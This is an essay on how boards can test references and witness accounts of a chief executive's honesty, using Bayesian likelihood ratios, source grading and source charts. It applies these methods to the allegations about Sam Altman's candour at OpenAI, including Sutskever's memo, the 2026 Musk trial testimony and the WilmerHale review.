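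Candidates usually choose their own referees. Bednall observes that most people can find at least one colleague who will speak well of them. A colleague who could write only a weak letter will often decline. Those who agree may be friends of the candidate, and may worry that the candidate will trace any criticism to them. Bednall adds that some employers praise poor performers to get rid of them.

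This makes praise weak evidence and a reservation strong evidence. Suppose a referee from the leader's own list would express a serious doubt about honesty 5% of the time if the leader is trustworthy and 20% of the time if not. If the board starts with a 20% suspicion that the leader is untrustworthy, a favourable reference lowers it to only 17%, while a doubtful one raises it to 50%. Now suppose the board picks a referee who is freer to criticise but may also hold a grudge, so the chances of a serious doubt rise to 15% and 50%. Praise from this referee lowers the suspicion to 13%, and criticism raises it to 45%. With these invented figures, praise from one referee the board picked lowers suspicion about as much as praise from three on the leader's list, even if those three judged separately.

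*What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) found some evidence of this lopsidedness. Very few features of a letter predicted how a student would do. Among the exceptions, students whose letters included comments that were not positive were more likely to finish at the bottom of the class, and those described as "the best" among their peers were more likely to be elected to an honour society. Both kinds of comment are rarer than ordinary praise, which a letter writer can give to almost anyone.

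Boards should not read too much into a lukewarm phrase, though. Bednall reports that letters about women contain more hedges and faint praise, such as "needs minimal supervision", which can lead employers to judge the women more harshly. The difference disappears when referees fill in a structured questionnaire. A board comparing a man and a woman from free-form letters could mistake a difference in how referees write about men and women for a difference between the candidates.

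### When the law rewards silence

Some referees say almost nothing because they fear lawsuits. In the 1970s and 1980s, former employees in the United States began to sue over references, usually for defamation or breach of privacy. According to QIC-WD, many employers responded by refusing to give references or by confirming only that someone had worked for them. Many states then passed laws to protect employers who give honest references in good faith, but employers have been slow to relax. Other people have sued because an employer kept quiet about a danger.

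The case of *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* shows how references can mislead. In 2001 a group of anaesthetists in Louisiana dismissed one of its doctors, whom colleagues suspected of misusing the painkiller Demerol on duty. The dismissal letter said that he had come to work impaired. About two months later, two doctors from the group wrote him letters of recommendation. One, who had signed the dismissal letter, called him an excellent clinician. The other recommended him highly.

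Kadlec, a hospital in Washington State, also sent a detailed questionnaire to the Louisiana hospital where the doctor had practised. The Louisiana hospital left the questions unanswered and replied with a short letter giving the dates he had been on its staff. Kadlec took him on. In November 2002, a patient suffered permanent brain damage during a routine operation for which the doctor was the anaesthetist.

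Kadlec settled with the patient's family and sued the anaesthetists and the Louisiana hospital over their letters. A jury found against both. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the anaesthetists' liability because their praise was misleading. It cleared the hospital, which had said nothing false and, under Louisiana law, had no duty to volunteer what it knew.

The ruling gives cautious employers a reason to confirm only the dates of employment, and boards a reason to treat such a reply as inconclusive. The Louisiana hospital had answered similar enquiries about other doctors in full at around that time. Kadlec might have learned this if it had telephoned to ask whether short letters were the hospital's normal practice. A board may learn a lot from a dates-only reply if the company sends one for a single former executive, but nothing if it sends them for everybody.

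Since 2017, British financial regulators have required firms filling certain senior or sensitive roles to ask for a "regulatory reference" from each candidate's employers over the past six years. Firms use these references to assess whether the candidate is "fit and proper" for the role. Past employers that are also regulated must reply on a standard form and disclose disciplinary action for breaking conduct rules, findings that the person was unfit, and anything else relevant to the decision. The six-year limit does not apply to serious misconduct. If a firm later discovers something that would have changed its reference, it must send a correction. It also can't promise a departing executive, as part of a settlement, that it will leave anything out of the reference.

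The duty to correct references is especially useful because misconduct often comes to light after people leave. But the system depends on firms having investigated, and a firm that wants to avoid trouble can let someone resign before it reaches a finding. An unfair finding may also follow a person from job to job, so the regulator expects firms to let people comment on allegations before including them in a reference.

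No such rule covers AI companies, but a dispute over one of Altman's earlier jobs suggests how one could help. Altman left the presidency of Y Combinator in 2019. The Washington Post reported in November 2023 that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, had flown in to dismiss him. Graham wrote in 2024 that nobody had fired Altman, and that he had chosen OpenAI after Y Combinator told him he could not run both full time. A written reference from 2019 that gave the reason he left, and that Y Combinator had a duty to correct, would have been more useful to OpenAI's board than conflicting recollections.

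A board can copy parts of the British system by contract. It can ask a candidate to sign a waiver that allows past employers to answer fully, and it can promise in its own executives' contracts to give honest references about them. A candidate who won't sign may have a good reason, such as not wanting a present employer to know about the job search. The board should ask why before drawing conclusions, and it can usually address the concern by delaying some calls until it is ready to make an offer.

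### Whether a manipulator earns good references

All of this assumes that referees know roughly what the leader is like. A skilled manipulator would make sure that they don't.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, discusses people who are high in traits such as psychopathy and sadism, and who may be unusually determined to gain power. Many tests for these traits rely on the person's own answers, which a clever and self-controlled person can fake, so Althaus and Baumann call for research into measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate. References are an obvious candidate because someone other than the leader writes them, although the leader still has influence over those writers.

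Manipulation seems to work better on some audiences than on others. In 2010 Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare published a study of 203 managers and executives whose companies had picked them for development programmes. Those with more psychopathic traits tended to get better ratings for communication, creativity and strategic thinking, but worse ratings for teamwork, managing people and what they had achieved. Few of the 203 scored very high for psychopathic traits, so we can learn little from the study about extreme cases. But directors see a chief executive mostly in presentations, where someone with these traits would look best.

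One reason to ask subordinates is that they see the leader when nobody important is watching, but they can be wrong too. David Antonioni and Heejoon Park found in 2001 that liking a manager affected the ratings given by subordinates and peers more than those given by supervisors. A manipulator may charm a favoured circle of staff, and an honest leader who has just closed a popular project may get harsh ratings from the people who worked on it.

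A gap between the two groups' ratings doesn't prove manipulation, because superiors' and subordinates' ratings of managers correlate so weakly in general that many honest people must have gaps of some size. Suppose directors rate a chief executive at 9 for honesty and direct reports give a 5. The board can look into the reasons for the difference. If the direct reports describe times when the chief executive told them one thing and the directors another, the board can compare the messages with its minutes. If they complain about long hours and sudden changes of plan, the gap probably has little to do with honesty.

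Former colleagues and suppliers whom the leader no longer needs are especially useful referees. A manipulator has less reason to keep flattering an assistant who left three years ago or a supplier whose contract has ended. They also have less to fear from the leader, unless they work in an industry where the leader's friends control the money. A referee whom the leader has charmed may be unable to judge the leader's honesty, but can still report facts, such as whether the safety panel had met by 3 March.

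### A short interview form

The board should choose the referees by role before it knows who holds the roles. A reasonable list for a serving chief executive would have about ten people:

- four drawn at random from those who reported to the chief executive on a fixed date in the past
- the person who prepares papers for the board
- the person in charge of safety testing
- two former direct reports who left at least a year ago
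- someone at a partner company and an outside evaluator who have dealt with the chief executive directly

The chief executive can add two names, and the board should keep those two people's answers separate from the rest. For an outside candidate, the board can contact people in the same roles at the candidate's last two employers, once it has permission.

Interviews should take place by telephone or in person, since OPM prefers structured telephone calls to written requests. The interviewer should ask everyone the same questions in the same order and note how each referee knows what they report. NeoAcademic suggests scoring each letter of recommendation on a numerical scale instead of relying on an overall impression. Interview answers can be scored the same way, provided that each interviewer scores them before hearing what anyone else thought.

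Ordinary forms, like the one in eCampusOntario's *7.4 Reference Checking*, begin with how the referee knows the candidate and then ask about strengths and areas for development. The first question is worth keeping, but the others invite general praise, which predicts little. In an interview with strategy+business, *How Your Hiring Process Could Predict Unethical Behavior*, Taya Cohen, who led the research on moral character at work, says there is growing evidence that people can judge character accurately from open-ended questions about behaviour. Her evidence concerns candidates' answers about themselves, so it applies to references only by analogy.

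1. When did you work with this person, and which of their meetings and decisions did you see for yourself?
2. Think of the last three times they told the board, a regulator or the staff something that you were able to check. What did they say, and was it right?
3. Describe a time when they had bad news for someone who could have stopped them. When did that person find out, and how?
4. Tell us about a commitment that they couldn't keep. What did they say to the people who were relying on it?
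5. When did somebody last overrule them, and what did they do next?
6. Think of the other executives you have worked for. How many were quicker to correct their own mistakes?
7. What should we have asked you about, and who would give us a different answer?
8. What would change your mind about this person?

The second question is about the last three occasions because a referee who can choose freely will pick the best or the worst. The sixth is a comparison because a lenient referee may call every executive honest but still has to place this one somewhere among them.

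The last question is meant to reveal what the referee's opinion is based on. A colleague who trusts the leader might say they would change their mind if the panel's minutes showed that it hadn't approved the release. A critic might say the same about an email from the leader correcting the mistake. Both answers give the board a document to look for. A referee who says that nothing could change their mind may still have seen something important, so the interviewer should return to the events they described and give their general opinion little weight.

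## Testing each witness and counting the independent ones

A board that has called referees and collected letters and emails may have a dozen accounts of the same leader. Some witnesses saw the conduct, others only heard about it, and several may have heard about it from the same person. The board has to test each account and trace its source before combining them.

### Three questions for one witness

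David Schum, an American scholar who studied evidence in law and intelligence work, divided a witness's credibility into three questions. Could the witness observe the event well enough to get it right? Did they base their belief on what they observed, or on what they expected or wanted? Do they say what they believe?

Suppose a colleague wrongly reports that the chief executive told the board, "The panel has approved this." The colleague may have made an honest mistake, either because the phone line was bad or because they already thought the chief executive was a liar and so heard "should approve" as "has approved". Or they may be lying because they want the chief executive's job.

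Doubts about each question multiply. Suppose each step goes right 90% of the time and mistakes are equally likely in either direction. The report is then correct if all three steps go right, or if two go wrong and cancel out:

Chance that the report is correct = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.756

Likelihood ratio = 0.756 / 0.244 ≈ 3.1

Testimony from a witness who is fairly good at everything therefore has a ratio of about 3, like the colleague's accusation in the director's first calculation. The table lists other cases.

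| Observes correctly | Believes what they observed | Says what they believe | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 33 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 99% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 1.0 |

The result would be the same if the 60% were in any other column, so a board should work on whichever question it is least sure about. With Altman's critics, what they could observe often matters more than whether they are sincere, though when people argue about a leader's critics, they usually argue about sincerity.

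Each retelling adds another person who can mishear, misjudge or misreport. If everyone in the chain is as good as the 90% witness, a first-hand account has a likelihood ratio of 3.1, a second-hand account 1.7 and a third-hand account 1.3. These would raise a 20% suspicion to 44%, 30% and 25% respectively. A document can strengthen a second-hand account, because the board can read the document without relying on the people who passed the account along.

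### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long graded reports from human sources in two parts. In the version NATO adopted, a letter from A to F rates the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility. An A source has a record of complete reliability, while an E source is unreliable. A 1 means other sources confirm the information, while a 5 means it is improbable. An F means nobody can judge the source yet, and a 6 means the same for the information.

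The two grades are separate because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a bad one can be right. But American army researchers who studied the system in the 1960s found that people mostly gave matching grades, so a trusted source's report was rated highly whatever it contained. A board can avoid this by having one person grade the claims with the names removed and another grade the sources.

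Most colleagues should start at F, which means only that the board hasn't yet checked anything they have told it. If a safety researcher gives the board four dates and all four match the calendar, the board can raise the grade.

### Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's independent directors had been discussing Altman with Sutskever and asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He sent them a 52-page memo about Altman by disappearing email, alleging "a consistent pattern of lying" on the first page. He also sent a similar memo about Greg Brockman. He didn't show Altman the memo about him because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

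On 1 October 2025, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition. He said most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then went through the memo and asked him who he had talked to about each episode.

One passage in the memo stated that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against one another. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, so the memo's version was third-hand at best. Sutskever had not checked the claim with Lightcap. He also had not asked Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's previous job, or Jason Kwon about a safety dispute in which the memo quoted Kwon's opinion. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. When Eddy asked why not,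 Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me," and said he had "fully believed" Murati.

Sutskever's testimony fares differently on each of Schum's three questions. He almost certainly said what he believed. He wrote the memo for a few directors and worried that it would leak, so he was not trying to impress the public. Two years later he confirmed under oath that the memo had reflected his view and that he had thought dismissal was appropriate. But he had personally observed little of what the memo described. His belief may also have been stronger than his evidence justified, because he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board on which Altman's friends were not obviously a majority. Screenshots that fitted his conclusion would have seemed more convincing to him than to a newcomer.

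Some of the memo did rest on Sutskever's own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had heard one account himself, and Pachocki could supply the other. Another item blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright. That complaint is about indecision, so a board looking for dishonesty should consider it separately.

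He later told Eddy that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, but in hindsight he hadn't known. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". When she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, however, he said no. His deposition therefore isn't a retraction of the memo, although Altman's critics can't present all 52 pages as eyewitness evidence.

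The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including the executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever did not know whether the directors had talked to them.

The claim about Y Combinator shows why the two grades should stay separate. When the memo arrived, a careful reader would have given that claim a 6, because it had passed through several people and nobody had checked it. Farrow and Marantz later talked to several Y Combinator founders and partners and read documents from the time. The interviews and documents all indicated that the parting was "not entirely mutual". Farrow and Marantz also report that Paul Graham told Y Combinator colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham and Altman both publicly deny that Altman was fired. The claim that partners pressed Altman to leave now deserves perhaps a 2, "probably true", even though the memo's own sourcing for it is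 no better than before.

### Following one claim to its source

Altman allegedly told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. He also allegedly gave OpenAI's legal department as his authority, wrongly. This allegation appears in so many places that it looks like one of the best-supported charges against him.

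The memo listed this under a heading about lying to Murati. Every screenshot in that section came from her, and Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel. His account repeats hers, so it adds only the evidence that a well-informed colleague found her believable.

A message from Kwon, then the general counsel, adds much more. Murati had asked him on Slack, the company's messaging service, about what Altman had told her. Kwon replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". He wrote this before anyone was fired, and he still works for OpenAI, so he had no obvious reason to harm Altman. Murati supplied the message, but her motives matter little if the company's servers have the same message.

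Murati then gave her own account in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". She had found that Altman's version and Kwon's "were not the same thing", so to be safe she made sure the model went through the panel. Her testimony adds a sworn statement and the only first-hand account of what Altman said. It also shows that she did the checking that Sutskever later left out.

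An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal". In their account, the representative disputed the importance of the exchange but didn't deny that it happened. The company has a point about the consequences, since the model went through the review in the end. But that doesn't settle whether Altman told Murati the truth, and the review took place because she hadn't relied on his answer.

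Tasha McCauley also repeated the charge in her deposition. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her saying that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. The India release was a separate episode from the year before, so either McCauley or the report of her testimony seems to have merged the two. She had received Sutskever's memo by email, and her account may therefore come from Murati as well.

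| Account | What it adds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sutskever's memo | Nothing first-hand | Almost everything |
| Kwon's message | A record from the time that he did not recognise the view Altman had credited to him | What he had told Altman earlier |
| Murati's deposition | Sworn, first-hand evidence of what Altman said, and the fact that the review took place | What Altman believed |
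| OpenAI's reply | No denial of the exchange, as reported | Altman's own explanation |
| McCauley's deposition | Probably nothing | Whether she knew of it other than through the memo |

The five accounts therefore trace back to two people. Murati can testify to what Altman told her and Kwon to what the legal department thought, so neither fully confirms the other. Still, her question to Kwon would be hard to explain if Altman had said nothing of the kind. The most likely innocent explanation is that Altman misunderstood an earlier conversation with Kwon, which would fit the word "impression". Messages between Altman and Kwon from the preceding weeks could support that explanation or rule it out.

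### The trial of spring 2026

The three-week trial in Musk's lawsuit began in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made Altman's honesty a central theme. According to The Standard, while cross-examining Altman, Molo cited comments from eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. These are the main people who testified about Altman's honesty on either side.

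| Witness | What they could observe | Interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mira Murati | What Altman told her and other executives | Founded a competitor in or after 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | What Altman told him | Co-founded a competitor in 2024, but kept a stake in OpenAI |
| Helen Toner | What Altman told the board | Lost her board seat when he returned |
| Tasha McCauley | What Altman told the board | Lost her board seat when he returned |
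| Shivon Zilis | What the board heard while she was a director | Works for a Musk company and has four children with him |
| Elon Musk | What Altman told him, mainly before 2019 | Brought the lawsuit and owns a competitor |
| Joshua Achiam | What Altman told him | Works for OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor | What Altman has disclosed since late 2023 | Chairs OpenAI's board |

Murati's evidence was the most direct. A lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, and after a long pause she said, "Not always." Khaleej Times reports that she described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, which makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy.

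Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause. She had given specific examples in 2024, which Transformer reported in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that Altman did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT, did not disclose that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and gave inaccurate information about safety processes.

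Zilis supports the ChatGPT example. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about its release without any communication to the directors. Her ties to Musk are so close that her general opinion of Altman should count for little. But she and Toner were both directors at the time, Toner has no such ties, and the board's emails from that month could confirm their accounts. Their agreement shows at most that Altman did not tell the board about the release. He may not have thought it needed the directors' attention, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview".

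Other testimony was less direct than it sounded. The Ringer (2026) quotes McCauley as saying that Altman had presided over "a toxic culture of lying", and DW reports that Molo put the phrase to Altman. But according to Transformer, McCauley and Toner had written in The Economist in 2024 that senior leaders used this phrase in private to the board. The jury may therefore have heard Murati or Sutskever twice, once in their own words and once through McCauley.

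Altman's defenders also had firsthand evidence. Achiam was careful to testify only to what he knew, saying that Altman had been honest with him in "all of my direct experiences". Since Altman is accused of telling different people different things, one colleague's good experience reduces the likely scale of the problem without contradicting Murati. Taylor joined the board after the events of 2023, so he couldn't observe them, but his testimony is useful evidence about Altman since his return. He said that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. Someone could compare that note with Altman's investments.

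Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." Molo then asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His answer proves only that people said it, and he also testified that he did not believe he had misled people in business. His lawyers later called Molo's questions "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in a brief, Tech Brew reports. That is fair insofar as a lawyer's question is not evidence, but several of the people Molo quoted had testified under oath.

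Musk himself did poorly as a witness. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts how OpenAI's lawyer produced documents that contradicted his testimony. Other witnesses told jurors that he had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). One OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him over safety (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). Only the contradicted testimony bears on whether Musk tells the truth. Even if nothing had contradicted him, his opinion of Altman would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because he would have accused Altman in this lawsuit whatever the facts were.

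Musk's faults don't discredit the witnesses his lawyers called. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake in OpenAI "just felt aggressive to me". The safety researcher Rosie Campbell said that Musk's company xAI probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Witnesses who criticise both sides are unlikely to be saying only what one side wants.

The trial did not settle whether Altman was honest. Molo had told the jury in his closing argument that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants could not win. But on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Headlines that Altman "beat" Musk were accurate,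 as were headlines that colleagues had called Altman a liar under oath. Whether Musk sued in time had nothing to do with Altman's honesty, so the verdict shouldn't raise or lower anyone's opinion of Altman.

### Rivals who wrote things down early

Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Musk owns xAI. All four would gain if customers, recruits and investors stopped trusting Altman. That is a reason to discount what they say about him now. It applies less to what they wrote before they became competitors, provided that the board checks the dates and reads what the documents allege.

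Murati's earliest known complaint is a document dated 30 September 2022, about two years before she left OpenAI, with a title describing it as feedback that only Altman could see. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals caused chaos, and she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than have her hear them from others, as Field reports. Her own company didn't exist yet, so she can't have written the document to help it. The published passages are some help in judging her later testimony, because they show that she was unhappy before the rivalry began. But they are about management and don't accuse him of lying, which is the more serious charge.

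The screenshots that Murati gave Sutskever also predate her company. She had a different possible motive by then, because the board made her interim chief executive when it dismissed Altman. But she began working for his return almost at once that weekend, which counts against this explanation. Her conduct also raises another problem, because Toner complained in 2024 that some executives had tried to minimise what they told the board, and Transformer took her to mean Murati. Murati had reason to understate her concerns while she worked for Altman and to exaggerate them after she left. The records from 2022 and 2023 are the best guide to what she thought, because criticism at that time could only make her job harder.

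Amodei kept notes on Altman and Brockman for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked them private. They are part of a collection of more than 200 pages that includes emails and memos. He concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive proof in either his papers or Sutskever's.

One episode in the notes resembles the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. Altman summoned Amodei and his sister Daniela and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying anything. Altman then denied having made the claim, according to a person briefed on the meeting. Altman recalls it differently and says he accused the two only of "political behavior". In both stories he credits a colleague with a statement that the colleague doesn't recognise. Toner described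 the same thing in her testimony as "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths", The Ringer reports.

When independent witnesses describe the same unusual method, their accounts support each other more than general complaints would, because people who invent or exaggerate are unlikely to choose the same odd detail. But the witnesses do have to be independent. Sutskever's memo had sections on Altman's dealings with both Amodeis, so stories from Amodei's time at OpenAI had reached Murati and Sutskever before the directors read the memo. A reviewer could ask the unnamed executive, who belongs to neither camp as far as anyone has reported, what happened.

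The date of a note can also mislead. Amodei wrote that a conference in January 2018 was "in retrospect" one of many red flags, so he must have written or revised that passage later. The original files would show which entries he made within days of the events and which he made after he had fallen out with Altman. If Sutskever's account of Amodei's demands is right, Amodei was also competing for power inside OpenAI before he became its competitor.

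Toner has never run a rival company, but OpenAI's lawyer suggested that she had another interest. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) reports her saying that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever, who was not an ally of Altman's by then, testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at some point supported her removal. He also recalled that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. This testimony gives Altman an honest reason to have wanted Toner removed. It doesn't settle what he told the other directors, but they could say what they heard.

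A witness can also have interests that conflict with their testimony. When Sutskever gave his deposition, he still had a financial stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had reasons to protect the company as well as to harm it. This makes his refusal to withdraw the memo's conclusion more convincing and his concessions about second-hand knowledge slightly less convincing.

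### How two reporters tested rumours

Farrow and Marantz faced the same problem on a larger scale. They conducted a hundred-odd interviews, including with Altman's friends, enemies and competitors, and talked to Altman himself more than a dozen times. They read the memos and the notes instead of relying on descriptions of them. When Altman or OpenAI denied a claim or did not remember an event, they usually printed the answer next to the claim.

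The most instructive part of the reporters' work is an accusation they rejected. People at several rival companies and investment firms hinted to them at the same grave claim about Altman's private life. Intermediaries with direct connections to Musk, including at least one he had paid, were also circulating dozens of pages of hostile research on Altman. The reporters spent months investigating the claim, conducted dozens of interviews and found no evidence for it. They concluded that it appeared to be untrue.

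Many apparently unconnected people in the industry were repeating that story, but none of them had seen anything. A reader who only counted the people repeating it would have believed it. Competitors will pass on a damaging rumour whether it is true or false, so ten of them repeating it can be weaker evidence than the account of one assistant who was in the room.

The reporters threw the story out, which gives readers some reason to trust their handling of the stories they kept. But many of their sources are unnamed, so a reader can't tell whether a "board member" in one paragraph is also behind a claim in another. They also report that most of the people they interviewed thought Altman had an exceptional will to power. That may not be true of most people who have worked with him, because the interviews depended on whom the reporters called and who chose to answer.

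### Drawing a source chart

A board can find out how many sources it has by writing down every account and drawing an arrow from each one to wherever its author got the information. It keeps tracing until every line ends at a person who saw or heard the event, or at a record made at the time. It then counts those people and records, each only once.

The chart for the decision to dismiss Altman starts with four directors. Toner has said that all four concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. Sutskever relied partly on his own dealings with Altman but much more on Murati. Toner and McCauley relied on the board meetings they attended, on Sutskever's memo (and through it on Murati), and on senior leaders who confided in them, including Murati and Sutskever. Adam D'Angelo relied on the memo, which he had probably asked for. He voted for the dismissal and stayed on the board after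 Altman returned, which would make his own recollections unusually valuable.

One line on the chart loops back to Murati. According to Field, she texted Altman during the weekend after the dismissal that the directors had walked her through all their reasons. Some of those reasons had come from her. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and it is dangerous because a source can mistake their own report, repeated back to them, for confirmation.

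Later events have spread the allegations further but added hardly any original sources. The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry after the trial's allegations, and Republican attorneys general called for financial regulators to review Altman's investments, according to Tech Brew. Until those officials obtain documents or new witnesses, their inquiries add no evidence beyond what the jury heard.

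The chart does not lead only to Murati, however, and it looks different for each claim.

| Claim | Where the lines end |
| --- | --- |
| Altman misstated the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, and Kwon's message |
| Altman told the board that a panel had approved several GPT-4 features | The directors at the meeting, and the panel's documents |
| The board did not hear about ChatGPT before its launch | Toner and Zilis |
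| Altman accused the Amodeis of a plot and then denied it | The Amodeis, and perhaps the executive they brought in |
| Y Combinator's partners pressed Altman to leave | Several founders and partners, and documents from the time |

Murati doesn't appear in four of the rows, which is hard to explain if the whole case is her grievance. But few of the rows trace back to more than two or three people, which weakens the claim that the case is the verdict of dozens of insiders.

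### Putting the accounts together

Independent witnesses are powerful. Suppose a director starts with a 20% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 4, and five witnesses each report the same thing with a likelihood ratio of 3. If their accounts are independent, the ratios multiply:

New odds = 1/4 × 3⁵ = 243/4, or about 98%

If three of the five only repeat what the other two told them, the director has two ratios to multiply instead of five.

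| Independent sources behind the five accounts | Combined likelihood ratio | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 243 | 98% |
| 3 | 27 | 87% |
| 2 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 | 3 | 43% |

The same five statements can therefore justify near-certainty or leave the claim more likely false than true. For most boards, an hour spent finding out who told whom will change the answer more than one spent deciding whether each witness deserves a 3 or a 4.

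People who repeat a story usually add some evidence, since they may know something that makes them believe or doubt it. The director should ask how much more likely this person, having already heard the story, would be to repeat it if it were true than if it were false. Someone who read the memo might repeat its claims in 77% of cases where they were true and 70% where they were false, a ratio of 1.1. Three such people would raise the 69% to only 75%. A third independent witness with a ratio of 3 would raise the 69% to 87%, and one who contradicted the other two just as strongly would lower it from 69% to 43%.

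Witnesses for the leader belong in the same calculation. Suppose the claim is that a chief executive habitually deceives colleagues. Perhaps 60% of a habitual deceiver's colleagues would testify, like Achiam, that they had always found the chief executive honest, compared with 95% of an honest leader's colleagues. Each such witness then has a ratio of 0.63. One would lower the 69% to 59%, and three independent ones would lower it to 36%. If the witnesses still work for the chief executive, the figures might be 90% and 97%, and all three together would lower the 69% only to 64%.

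These witnesses provide much stronger evidence about the general claim than about a specific one. Three colleagues who had good experiences with Altman can tell a director almost nothing about whether Altman misquoted Kwon to Murati, because he could have been honest with all three and still have done it. The director should do a separate calculation for each claim on the sheet, using only the witnesses who could have known about it.

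## Running the review and reaching a decision

Reviewers have to interview the witnesses, trace their accounts and read the messages. Both critics and defenders of the leader need reasons to accept the result. OpenAI's new board commissioned a review of this kind after Altman's return, and other boards can learn from what it did well and badly.

### The WilmerHale review of OpenAI

The directors who left the board in November 2023 did so on condition that someone independent investigated the allegations against Altman. Farrow and Marantz report that he first resisted any outside investigation, telling two people that it would make him look guilty, which he denies. He then accepted a "review" of "recent events". Two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, insisted on controlling it. Both had joined the board after close conversations with Altman. He had texted Microsoft's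 chief executive to propose them as directors alongside Adam D'Angelo, adding "and then bret handles the investigation".

A special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 and announced the outcome three months later. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and others.

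WilmerHale found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman and honestly expected his dismissal to ease management problems. But the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The firm attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust", not to worries about product safety, finances or statements to investors. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then expressed full confidence in him.

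These findings leave open whether Altman was candid with the board. WilmerHale confirmed that the old board's public statement, which accused him of a lack of candour, accurately described its reasons, but this means only that the directors believed the accusation. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the company had not explained what caused the loss of trust. "Did not mandate removal" is also a low bar, since a chief executive could mislead a board several times without obliging it to dismiss them.

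Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators did not at first contact important figures at the company. One employee complained that they cared only about "what happened during the board drama" and not about Altman's record of honesty. Others held back because they doubted the investigators would protect their anonymity. Lawyers involved replied that the review was independent and "followed the facts wherever they led", and Taylor called it thorough.

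Most of these critics are unnamed, and some may just have wanted a different result. The published summary partly supports them, because it describes the task as a review of the events around the dismissal. But it also mentions management issues that people had raised with the old board and further issues that WilmerHale found, so the review covered more than one weekend.

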